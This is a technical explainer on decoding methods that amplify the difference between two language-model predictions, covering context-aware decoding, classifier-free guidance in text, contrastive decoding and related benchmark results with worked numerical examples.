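# Amplifying the difference a context makes to a language model's predictions

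## What does it mean to amplify the difference a context makes?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Each prediction depends on everything in the model's input, which includes the user's question and often a developer's instructions, a persona for the model to adopt, a document to answer from, or something the user has said about themselves. Running the model again without one of these pieces gives a second prediction. The difference that piece makes is the gap between the two predictions.

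Software can compute a model's predictions with and without the context, enlarge the difference between them, and then pick the next word. This gives an instruction that only faintly affects the output a stronger effect, without retraining the model or rewording the instruction. The idea comes from image generation, where *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) used it to trade variety for quality. Researchers have since applied it to text under several names, including classifier-free guidance, context-aware decoding and Context Steering. The core arithmetic is the same in each, and it uses numbers that chatbot users never see.

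### From text to a chosen token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by assigning a probability to every word that might follow. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next.

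The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

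Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change them, because it would multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The gap between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", so "all" is e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as probable.

Choosing a token from the model's probabilities is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Sampling, the more common method, draws a token at random, with each token's chance equal to its probability. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are each very improbable, but whose combined probability is high enough that plain sampling picks them fairly often and produces weird sentences.

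The usual remedy is temperature. The software divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits, and a high one narrows them. In the four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and to 0.95 at T = 0.1, while at T = 10 the four words are almost equally likely, at 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so "all" remains the most likely word in every case.

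Once the decoder has chosen a token, it appends the token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the randomness in this loop comes from drawing the token. With the same weights, input and numerical conditions, the network returns the same logits every time. Two predictions for the same position can therefore be compared number by number before a token is drawn.

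### Two runs and a shift

The context is the text whose effect we want to measure. The with-context run includes it, and the reference run omits it or replaces it with something neutral or opposite. A token's shift is its log-probability in the with-context run minus its log-probability in the reference run (natural logarithms throughout). The shift is positive if the context made the token more likely and negative if the context made it less likely.

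This set-up leaves some choices open, including where the context ends. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), which introduced context-aware decoding, uses a test in which the input asks for a quotation ending in the word "early" and then supplies the opening "Better late than". The paper treats the request as the context and keeps the opening words in both runs. If the opening words were also part of the context, the method would amplify the pull of the familiar proverb along with the effect of the request.

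The reference run can also vary. In its chatbot experiments, *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues, 2024) compared an edited system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) with the default one, so that the shift reflected only the edit. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow system prompts, measures the shift against a neutral prompt, then combines it with the model's own scores and a separately learned reward to rerank the most likely tokens. The reference can even come from a different, weaker model, as it did in the original version of contrastive decoding.

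*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why the choice of reference run matters. Its contexts are remarks that users make about themselves, such as "I am of low STEM proficiency", where STEM stands for science and technology subjects. Deleting this remark removes both the information that the user is weak in science and the information that science is the topic, so the shift favours any token to do with science. If the reference run instead contains the remark that the user is of high proficiency, the topic is present in both runs and drops out of the difference. The shift is therefore always the effect of having one context instead of a particular alternative.

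The common formula adds the shift to the with-context prediction some extra number of times:

new logit = with-context logit + α × (with-context logit − reference logit)

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, uses this expression to define the whole family. The number α sets the strength of the amplification. At α = 0 the second term vanishes and the model generates as usual. At α = 1 each token's shift is added a second time, since the with-context logits already include it once.

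The formula has logits in it and the shift is a difference of log-probabilities, but this makes no difference to the result. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token in that run, and softmax is blind to anything added equally to all tokens. Undoing the logarithms gives the same rule for probabilities:

new probability ∝ p(with) × (p(with) / p(reference))^α

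The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be divided by their sum to make them add up to one. The formula multiplies each token's ordinary probability by a bonus or penalty that depends on how many times more likely the context made that token. If the context changes no probabilities, every ratio is one and, as Shi and colleagues note, no value of α has any effect.

### An example with four tokens

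Sanchez and colleagues instructed GPT4All, an openly available chat model, to respond enthusiastically and asked it what the Cambridge Analytica scandal was. Ordinary sampling produced a sober paragraph beginning with "The", while strong guidance produced an answer that began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

In a toy example of choosing that first word, the context is "answer enthusiastically" and the vocabulary consists of "The", "Oh", "Wow" and a junk token, a meaningless fragment that fits nowhere.

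| Token | Without the context | With the context | Ratio | Shift | Amplified, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 0.16 |
| "Oh" | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| "Wow" | 0.00999 | 0.099 | 9.91 | 2.29 | 0.40 |
| junk | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.04 |

We get the last column at α = 1 by multiplying each with-context probability by its ratio. The products are 0.40 for "The", 1.00 for "Oh", 0.98 for "Wow" and 0.10 for the junk token. They add up to 2.48, and dividing each by 2.48 gives the probabilities in the table.

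The instruction more than triples the probability of "Oh", but in the with-context column "The" is still twice as likely. A greedy decoder would choose "The" with or without the instruction, so anyone reading the output would conclude that the instruction had no effect on the first word. Amplification makes the effect visible. "Oh" becomes as likely as "The" at a strength of about 0.43 and is well ahead by α = 1, with "Wow" just behind it.

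Lowering the temperature would not have done this. At T = 0.5 the with-context probabilities become roughly 0.78 for "The", 0.20 for "Oh" and 0.02 for "Wow", so "The" becomes more likely. Halving the temperature squares the with-context probabilities. Amplifying at α = 1 also squares them but then divides by the reference probabilities, and only the division can change their order. If the reference run gave every token the same probability, the division would cancel out and amplification would be equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α). Any claim that the contrast itself helps therefore has to account for the effect of a lower temperature.

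The junk token's probability rose from one in a thousand to about one in 25. Its probability was tiny in both runs, but the larger of two tiny numbers can easily be a hundred times the smaller. The formula weights tokens by this ratio, however small the probabilities are, and the junk token's share keeps growing as α rises.

So far the formula has covered a single token, but an answer is a sequence of tokens. Nobody can apply the formula to all possible answers at once because there are too many. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of only 20 tokens. The methods therefore repeat the comparison at each step, appending the chosen token to both inputs. Suppose the first token drawn is "Oh". From then on, the reference run still has no instruction, but its answer begins with "Oh", and a model that continues from that opening will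 probably use a lively tone anyway. The remaining shift covers only what the instruction adds beyond what the words so far imply.

Running the model twice per token also takes almost double the computation of ordinary generation, according to Sanchez and colleagues. The software needs the model's scores too, so it can't work with commercial models whose providers return only finished text. According to He and colleagues, their method works with commercial models if the interface returns log-probabilities.

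### One dial with several scales

Papers define the strength of amplification differently, so the same number can mean different things. In the formula so far, α is the number of extra steps away from the reference, starting from the with-context prediction. Sanchez and colleagues instead start from the reference prediction and count all the steps, including the one that reaches the with-context prediction. Their strength, γ, is 1 for ordinary generation, so γ = 1 + α.

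| Method | Dial | Context removed | Ordinary generation | Shift added once more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance, text | γ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Context-aware decoding | α | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Context Steering | λ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier-free guidance, images | w | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last rows are easy to confuse because the method has the same name in both. Ho and Salimans measure guidance strength from the conditional prediction, so a strength of 1 in their paper doubles the shift, whereas in the text version it means no guidance. The enthusiastic reply about Cambridge Analytica came from γ = 5, which is α = 4.

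Directly below their formula for logits, He and colleagues print a version for probabilities in which λ = 0 would remove the context. The exponent in that version should be 1 + λ to match the logit formula. Their sample outputs are consistent with the logit formula, since the context still has an effect at λ = 0. For a user who says "I am a toddler", the explanation of Newton's second law is plainly addressed to a small child.

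A strength α between −1 and 0 weakens the context's influence. In the four-token example, α = −0.5 gives about 0.79 for "The", 0.18 for "Oh" and 0.03 for "Wow", which lies between the predictions with and without the context. At α = −1 the with-context logits cancel, leaving only the reference prediction. Below −1 the output moves away from the context. At λ = −1 the toddler's explanation becomes an ordinary one with the equation F = ma, and at λ = −3 it becomes stiffer and opens with the law's formal name.

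### The shift as a measurement

At α = 0 the shift does not change the output, but we can still compute it and summarise it with three standard quantities from information theory.

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated. The shift of a single token, such as the 1.20 for "Oh", is the pointwise mutual information between the context and that token, given the rest of the text. Shi and colleagues describe their method in these terms.

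The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average shift over all tokens, weighted by their with-context probabilities. It is zero when the context changes nothing and positive otherwise. In the example it is 0.35. Swapping the two runs gives 0.23, so the result depends on which run is the reference.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes that asymmetry. It takes the midpoint of the two distributions, measures the KL divergence of each from the midpoint, and averages the two results. It is at most the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and for the four tokens it is about 0.07.

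The junk token has by far the largest shift, but it contributes only 0.005 to the KL divergence of 0.35 because the average weights it by its probability of one in a thousand. A rare token that could spoil an amplified answer may therefore hardly affect a measurement of the same context's influence, so amplifying the shift and using it to measure influence require separate evidence.

It is still unclear whether amplification helps models follow real instructions or stay closer to real documents outside a toy vocabulary, and whether any improvement comes from the contrast. Amplification can also distort predictions. The step that made the answer enthusiastic also made a junk token forty times as likely and a good opening word less likely. If the context is a persona or a user's opinion, the same step might make the model exaggerate the persona or flatter the user. It is also unclear how much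 we can learn from the shift about an instruction's influence on one answer or on a model's behaviour in general.

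## How does contrastive decoding between two models work?

Contrastive decoding picks each token by comparing the predictions of two language models, usually a large one and a small one. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for amplifying a context, and the method includes a rule that excludes junk tokens like the one in the four-token example. The idea of scoring text by a difference between predictions is older and began as a way to make chatbots' replies less dull.

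### Earlier uses of the difference

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on film subtitles and found that its likeliest reply to many questions, including "what is your name", was "I don't know". People say this so often that it is a fairly likely reply to anything. The researchers therefore scored replies by how much more likely the message made them:

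score = log p(reply given message) − λ × log p(reply)

At λ = 1, this is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply, which is why the method is called mutual-information decoding. It is also equivalent to the amplification formula, because dividing that formula by 1 + α gives the expression above with λ = α/(1 + α) and doesn't change which reply scores highest. So λ = 0.5 corresponds to a strength of α = 1, and λ = 1 corresponds to an infinite strength.

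On film dialogue, the variety of words in the replies more than tripled, and their overlap with the real replies rose by about a third. But the second term penalises fluent sentences as well as generic ones, so some replies were ungrammatical. The fix was to apply the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence.

Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, ran the same model on the full text and on only the last part of it. In their example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha and is later asked for her name. A small dialogue model gave "Natasha" a probability of 1.7% with the whole conversation and 0.0042% with only the end of it. Amplifying this difference at a strength of 0.5 raised the probability of "Natasha" to 20.5%, compared with 2.2% for "Alex".

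They also tested boosting on passages whose last word people can guess only after reading the whole passage. It raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) from 57% to 74%. The best strength, converted to α, fell from 1.5 for the smallest model to 0.25 for the largest, GPT-3, which suggests that larger models already made better use of distant text. In dialogue, strong boosting again produced ungrammatical replies, some with invented words.

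Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used separate models for the contrast. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on toxic online comments (the anti-expert) and another on harmless ones (the expert), and used the difference to steer an ordinary GPT-2:

new logit = base logit + α × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

The ordinary model produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 52% of harmless prompts. At α = 2 this fell to 13%. Liu and colleagues also used the base model as its own expert, which turns the equation into the common formula with the toxic model as the reference run. The share of prompts with at least one toxic text was then 19%, but the text was noticeably less fluent.

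### The expert, the amateur and the mask

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, did away with the special training. They took two ready-made models from the same family and called the large one the expert and the small one the amateur. Both tend to repeat themselves and wander off topic, but the amateur does so more. A token that is much likelier under the expert is therefore probably a good choice, and its score is:

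score = log p(expert) − log p(amateur)

In one example, the expert assigns high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text has already used, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The difference between the two models' scores is much higher for "1961" than for the other words.

On its own, this score can rank a very unlikely token first. In the same example, the expert gives the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10^−9, and the amateur gives it 8 × 10^−14. The first is almost 40,000 times the second, so "NetMessage" gets the highest score. The score can also rank the right token too low when the choice is easy. After "unic", both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so it scores almost zero and bad continuations score higher.

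The plausibility mask deals with both errors. At each position the decoder finds the expert's likeliest token and excludes every token with less than a tenth of that token's probability. It then compares scores among the tokens that remain. "NetMessage" is gone, and after "unic" only the correct ending survives, so its low score doesn't matter. (The papers call the threshold of 0.1 α, but it has nothing to do with the strength α used here.)

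In the four-token example, "The" has a with-context probability of 0.60, so the cut-off is 0.06 and the junk token, at 0.001, is removed. At a strength of 1, the other three tokens end up with probabilities of 0.17 for "The", 0.42 for "Oh" and 0.41 for "Wow". Ranking by the pure difference would put "Wow" first, because it has the largest ratio of the three, although its with-context probability is just under 0.10. The mask removes nonsense, but a fairly unlikely token can still be ranked first.

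For the main experiment, Li, Holtzman and colleagues gave the models the first 32 words of news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction and generated 256 more tokens. The experts had 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters, and their amateurs had 100 million and 125 million. They compared contrastive decoding with the usual alternative, nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold most of the probability. On Wikipedia text with the larger expert, contrastive decoding scored 0.69 on a measure of how well the continuation stays on the prompt's topic, and nucleus sampling scored 0.55, with almost equal variety of wording. Averaged over all settings, human raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. For the fluency of fiction from the smaller expert, however, 49% preferred nucleus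 sampling and 40% preferred contrastive decoding.

The mask turned out to be essential. Without it, a score for resemblance to human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

In this experiment, the amateur received only the last token of the prompt, so the two models differed in context as well as size. When the researchers gave the amateur the whole prompt, raters barely noticed a difference in coherence (42% against 40%), so the size difference probably accounted for most of the effect. The method failed at summarisation because a small summariser's most likely outputs are already good, and steering away from them made the summaries worse.

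### Keeping the expert's prediction as the base

The original score discards the expert's own ranking once the mask has done its job. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put it back:

new logit = (1 + α) × expert logit − α × amateur logit

This is the common formula again, and it becomes the original method as α grows without limit. They kept the mask and used Meta's first LLaMA models, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the amateur. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with worked examples in the prompt.

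| Expert's parameters | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| 30 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| 65 billion | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

A moderate contrast strength helped every model, but a strength of 1 made the largest one perform worse than it did with no contrast. The amateur also had to be weak enough. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the largest expert's score to 49.9%, while a checkpoint of the same amateur from a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. Contrast gave no consistent gain when the prompt had no worked solutions.

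Contrastive decoding lowered scores on several other tasks. The largest model fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on the trivia test TriviaQA, and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, which tests science facts. The 30-billion-parameter model lost 3.6 points on commonsense questions, though the largest lost only 0.4. Accuracy on plain arithmetic problems also fell slightly. O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 word problems by hand and found that arithmetic errors had risen from 4 to 8, while missed steps and misunderstandings had fallen from 46 to 41. The sample is small, but the result fits their view that the contrast amplifies whatever the expert has learned better than the amateur, since the two may not differ much in simple arithmetic.

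Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared the two formulas in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the expert and the 7-billion-parameter version as the amateur. On programming problems, the original formula raised the pass rate from 28.7% to 37.2%, and the version that keeps the expert's logits raised it to 33.5%. On GSM8K, neither formula raised the expert's 64.2% by even one percentage point. The models had already been trained on GSM8K problems, which may have left less for the contrast to improve.

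### Extrapolating to a larger model

Why should subtracting a worse model's prediction help? Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, answer with a straight line. If a token's logit is 2 in the small model and 3 in the large one, a still larger model would presumably give it more than 3. The formula starts at the expert's logit and continues in the same direction by α times the gap. If logits change linearly with the logarithm of model size, the result is proportional to the logit of a hypothetical model whose size is given by:

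log(hypothetical size) = log(expert size) + α × (log(expert size) − log(amateur size))

In the version that keeps the expert's logits as a base, the two are equal. For the 65-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models in the table, this gives about 170 billion parameters for α = 0.25, 430 billion for α = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion for α = 1. A line drawn through two points may not hold as far out as α = 1, where the 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy collapsed.

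Under this account, a wider gap in size between the two models should help, because points further apart support a longer extrapolation. Both earlier papers found that a wider gap helps. The models should also share their training data, since otherwise the extrapolation would extend differences in data as well as in size.

The extrapolation view predicts a failure that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to "Bees". Both models give "Bees" a high probability, so its logit hardly changes with model size. Only the expert also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", so that logit rises steeply with size and the extrapolation ranks it first. The mask doesn't remove "Invertebrates", because the expert gives it enough probability to pass.

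If this is right, contrastive decoding should help less when a question is easy. Chang and colleagues tested it on science questions with a 6.9-billion-parameter expert, using perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer more probability. With the question alone, contrast lowered perplexity from 8.13 to 7.74. With the relevant facts added to the prompt, contrast barely changed it, from 5.70 to 5.69. Their replacement method, which uses models of several sizes to fit curves that level off, lowered perplexity with the added facts to 5.02.

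The theorem holds only for finite strengths, so it doesn't cover the original paper's main experiments. The experiments with the 13-billion-parameter expert used the pure difference, and those with GPT-2 subtracted twice the amateur's logits. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why such settings helped with creative writing.

### Before and after instruction training

The two models can be the same size. Developers pre-train a model on a huge body of text and then post-train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the post-trained version as the expert and the pre-trained version as the amateur. Knowledge that both versions share should largely cancel out, leaving what post-training added.

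The researchers also used the contrast to generate training data. Three "teacher" models answered about 250,000 real user instructions, once normally and once with contrastive decoding and the mask, and three "student" models were then trained on each set of answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, the contrastive data gave a higher win rate than the normal data for all nine pairs of teacher and student. In one typical case, the rate rose from 69.5% to 76.0%. Eight of the nine pairs still improved after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, but only five improved on MT-Bench, a smaller test.

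A separate AI judge rated the two sets of answers about equally good, so the students weren't simply learning from better answers. Ichinose and colleagues argue that the contrast favours the tokens whose probability post-training raised most. Consistent with this, training a pre-trained model on the contrastive answers changed its parameters in a direction closer to that of the original post-training, though the match was still weak. In one experiment, the cosine similarity was 0.149 instead of 0.132, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

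### From a second model to a second prompt

Contrastive decoding can also use the same model twice, changing only its context. Li, Holtzman and colleagues noted that their method becomes mutual-information decoding if the amateur is the expert with a shortened context. O'Brien and Lewis later tried using the expert with incorrect worked solutions in its prompt as the reference. This raised the largest model's GSM8K score from 51.0% to 52.0%, compared with 56.8% when the reference was the small amateur. The incorrect solutions hadn't weakened the model enough, since it still solved 41% of the problems with them in its prompt.

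Contrasts within a single model have since become more common than contrasts between two models. Most of the sixteen contrastive methods that Wang and colleagues list in their 2026 survey compare two predictions from one model. For example, the two predictions may be made with and without a document, under opposite prompts, with a clear and a distorted image, or from earlier and later layers.

Contrasting two prompts on one model removes the need for a second model with the same vocabulary and similar training data. But it takes more computing time than using a small amateur, which at 1.5 billion parameters adds only about 2% to the work of a 65-billion-parameter expert. Contrasting a large model with a small one also tends to favour better text, because the large model is better, whereas contrasting two prompts favours whatever the first prompt makes more likely, whether or not that is an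 improvement.

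## How does classifier-free guidance work in text, and what did it improve?

Classifier-free guidance takes its name from image generation, where an earlier method used a separate classifier to strengthen a label's effect. Sanchez and colleagues brought it to text in 2023 and tested it on general benchmarks, programming and arithmetic. They derived the formula from Bayes' rule, so the shift also measures how strongly a piece of text suggests that the prompt came before it.

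### Guidance for images

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. The model can be given a label, such as "malamute", for what to draw. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol strengthened the label's effect with a second network, a classifier that recognises labels in noisy images. At each step, they adjusted the image to make the classifier more confident that it showed a malamute. They had to train a special classifier for this, since ordinary ones work on clean images. Ho and Salimans suspected that the method might partly work by fooling classifiers, which would inflate any quality score that relies on one.

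Classifier-free guidance removes the need for a classifier by training the image model with some labels hidden, so that the same network can predict both with and without a label. Hiding the labels of a random 10% or 20% of training examples was enough, and hiding half gave worse results.

On small pictures, raising the guidance strength from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier easily recognises, from 54 to 260. FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), improved from 1.80 to 1.55 at a strength of 0.1, then worsened to 26 as the strength increased further. Strongly guided pictures looked clearer individually, but they were less varied and had saturated colours.

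### Replacing the classifier with Bayes' rule

In text, the classifier's job would be to estimate p(context | text), the probability that a given context lies behind a given text. Sanchez and colleagues start by weighting every possible text by this probability, raised to the power γ:

new p(text) ∝ p(text) × p(context | text)^γ

Above γ = 1, which is ordinary prompting, the formula favours texts from which a reader could more easily guess the context. Bayes' rule expresses the classifier's probability in terms that a language model can supply:

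p(context | text) = p(text | context) × p(context) / p(text)

The factor p(context) is the same for every text, so it vanishes when the results are rescaled to sum to one. Substituting the rest gives:

new p(text) ∝ p(text) × (p(text | context) / p(text))^γ = p(text | context)^γ / p(text)^(γ−1)

With γ = 1 + α, this is the common formula again.

In the four-token example, the instruction to be enthusiastic made "Oh" 3.33 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, seeing an answer that begins with "Oh" makes it 3.33 times as likely that the instruction was there. The junk token, with a ratio of 100, is even stronger evidence of the instruction, though it is a terrible answer. Guidance favors text that is strong evidence of its prompt, and such text usually, but not always, answers the prompt well.

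Sanchez and colleagues illustrate the guidance scale γ with made-up continuations of "Today in France,". With no weight on the prompt, the continuation is "and chickens lay eggs". At γ = 1.5, it describes citizens celebrating Bastille Day.

The p(text) in Bayes' rule is an average over all the contexts that might have come before the text, weighted by how common they are. Running the model without the context approximates this average. The approximation is reasonable for a model that has only been pre-trained, because much of its training involves predicting text without seeing what came before. Developers train on stretches of text of limited length, and many of these begin partway through a document.

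This is also why guidance in text needs no extra training. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) explains that image models normally need either a second model or training with some of the labels removed, and proposes a way to avoid both. For the general benchmarks, Sanchez and colleagues started the reference run at the last token of the prompt.

### Why amplifying each token differs from amplifying the whole text

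The derivation is about whole texts, but the software amplifies one token at a time. Sanchez and colleagues connect the two by multiplying the formula over all the tokens. This hides a complication, because the software makes the new probabilities at each position sum to one by dividing by a number that depends on the text so far.

Suppose a model answers "How was the film?" in two words, and the context is again an instruction to be enthusiastic. With or without the instruction, the first word is equally likely to be "Quite" or "Really", and the second word after "Quite" is equally likely to be "good" or "nice". After "Really", "good" and "superb" are equally likely without the instruction, but "superb" has a probability of 0.9 with it. The table shows the results at γ = 2.

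| Answer | Without the context | With the context | Amplified token by token | Amplified as a whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quite good" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| "Quite nice" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| "Really good" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "Really superb" | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The instruction doesn't change the probabilities for the first word, so amplifying token by token leaves "Really" at 50%. Amplifying whole answers raises it to 62%, because "Really" can lead to "Really superb", which the instruction makes more likely.

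The missing factor is the number used for rescaling at each step, or the normaliser:

Z(text so far) = sum over all tokens of p(with)^γ / p(reference)^(γ−1)

In the example, Z is 1 after "Quite" and 1.64 after "Really". Multiplying the token-by-token probabilities by these numbers and rescaling gives the last column. When γ is above 1, Z equals 1 where the context changes nothing and grows as the two predictions differ more. Token-by-token guidance therefore gives too little weight, compared with the formula for whole texts, to openings after which the context will matter a lot.

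The same gap exists for temperature. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proved that lowering the temperature at each token is not equivalent to raising the probability of each whole text to a power. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) points out that an exact calculation would have to add up all possible continuations at every step. Any practical correction is therefore approximate.

Karan and Du's sampler goes back to a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the result using the probabilities of both full drafts. Sequential Monte Carlo instead extends several drafts in parallel and weights each one. *ReSight-SMC* (2026) multiplies the missing normaliser back into those weights, and *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses similar weights to correct text generated under constraints.

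The correction improves results in practice, at least for temperature. In *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved 62.3% of 500 competition mathematics problems with a low temperature at each token, 67.4% with Karan and Du's sampler, and 71.9% with an improved version of that sampler. Sanchez and colleagues tested only token-by-token guidance, so their results don't show how much a similar correction would improve it.

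### Results on general benchmarks

Sanchez and colleagues tested fifteen models from three families: GPT-2, Pythia and Meta's first LLaMA models. All date from 2023 or earlier, and the largest has 65 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without guidance (γ = 1) and with it (γ = 1.5) for the smallest and largest LLaMA models. The last column shows how many of the fifteen models improved.

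| Test | Task | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | Models improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 | 15 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 | 15 |
| ARC, easy | School science | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 | 15 |
| HellaSwag | Most plausible continuation | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 | 15 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 77.4 → 79.8 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 14 |
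| ARC, challenge | Harder school science | 41.5 → 43.9 | 55.6 → 59.0 | 11 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 | 10 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 6 |
| WinoGrande | What an ambiguous word refers to | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 | 0 |

The LAMBADA result attracted attention because Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had scored 77.9% without guidance. LAMBADA suits the method unusually well because the last word of each passage depends on the whole passage. The reference run starts from the prompt's final token, so the contrast penalises words that would fit almost anywhere. Coherence boosting, which contrasts a full text with only its ending, had helped GPT-2 on similar passages for the same reason.

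Sanchez and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent except on ARC's challenge set and WinoGrande, and they don't know why those two differ. But their figures suggest different exceptions. Most models improved on ARC's challenge set, while all four LLaMA models got worse on BoolQ and TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the GPT-2 models and the two smallest Pythia models improved, two more Pythia models stayed level, and all larger models got worse. Contrastive decoding between a large and a small model also lowered the largest LLaMA model's TriviaQA score. Trivia questions mainly test recall, so extra attention to the prompt may help little once the model understands the question.

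### Programming and arithmetic

Sanchez and colleagues tested longer answers on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks with automatic tests. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes the tests, and pass@100 is the share of tasks for which at least one of 100 attempts passes. The table shows the results for CodeGen-350M, a small model for writing code, at a temperature of 0.2.

| γ | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
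|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

A little guidance made single attempts slightly more reliable, but pass@100 fell at every strength of guidance. Sanchez and colleagues found many tasks that the model occasionally solved without guidance but never with it, because guidance removed the unusual attempts that were sometimes right. The loss was less consistent at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 0.6, pass@100 rose from 23.7% to 25.5% with γ = 1.1, but at 0.8 it fell at every strength. The paper also reports results for CodeGen models with 2 billion and 6 billion parameters, but the two sets of figures are identical at every setting, so at least one set is almost certainly a mistake.

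Two smaller experiments measured whether the code followed the prompt's explicit instructions. In the first, GPT-J, a general language model, had to write code in either a specified language or any language. It complied in 73% of 100 samples without guidance, 86% at γ = 1.25 and 77% at γ = 1.75. In the second, CodeGen-350M had to complete a function that draws a red square and returns it as a specified data type. Out of 1,600 attempts, the number that returned the right type rose from 289 to 546 at γ = 2, and the number that ran without errors rose from 419 to 574.

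At the same strength, the model's pass@1 on HumanEval fell by more than a fifth. The return type was written in the prompt, so amplifying the prompt's influence made the model more likely to follow it. A HumanEval prompt describes what a program should do but doesn't give the steps.

Results on arithmetic word problems were similarly split. Sanchez and colleagues asked WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, two models trained to follow instructions, to write out their reasoning before answering. Guidance increased the share of responses that ended with an answer in a valid format. Accuracy also rose at low strengths, but above γ = 1.5 the reasoning got worse and accuracy fell, even though the answers were still in a valid format. Both runs contained the reasoning written so far, so the method amplified only the influence of the original prompt. Sanchez and colleagues suggest amplifying the influence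 of the reasoning as well, but left this for later work.

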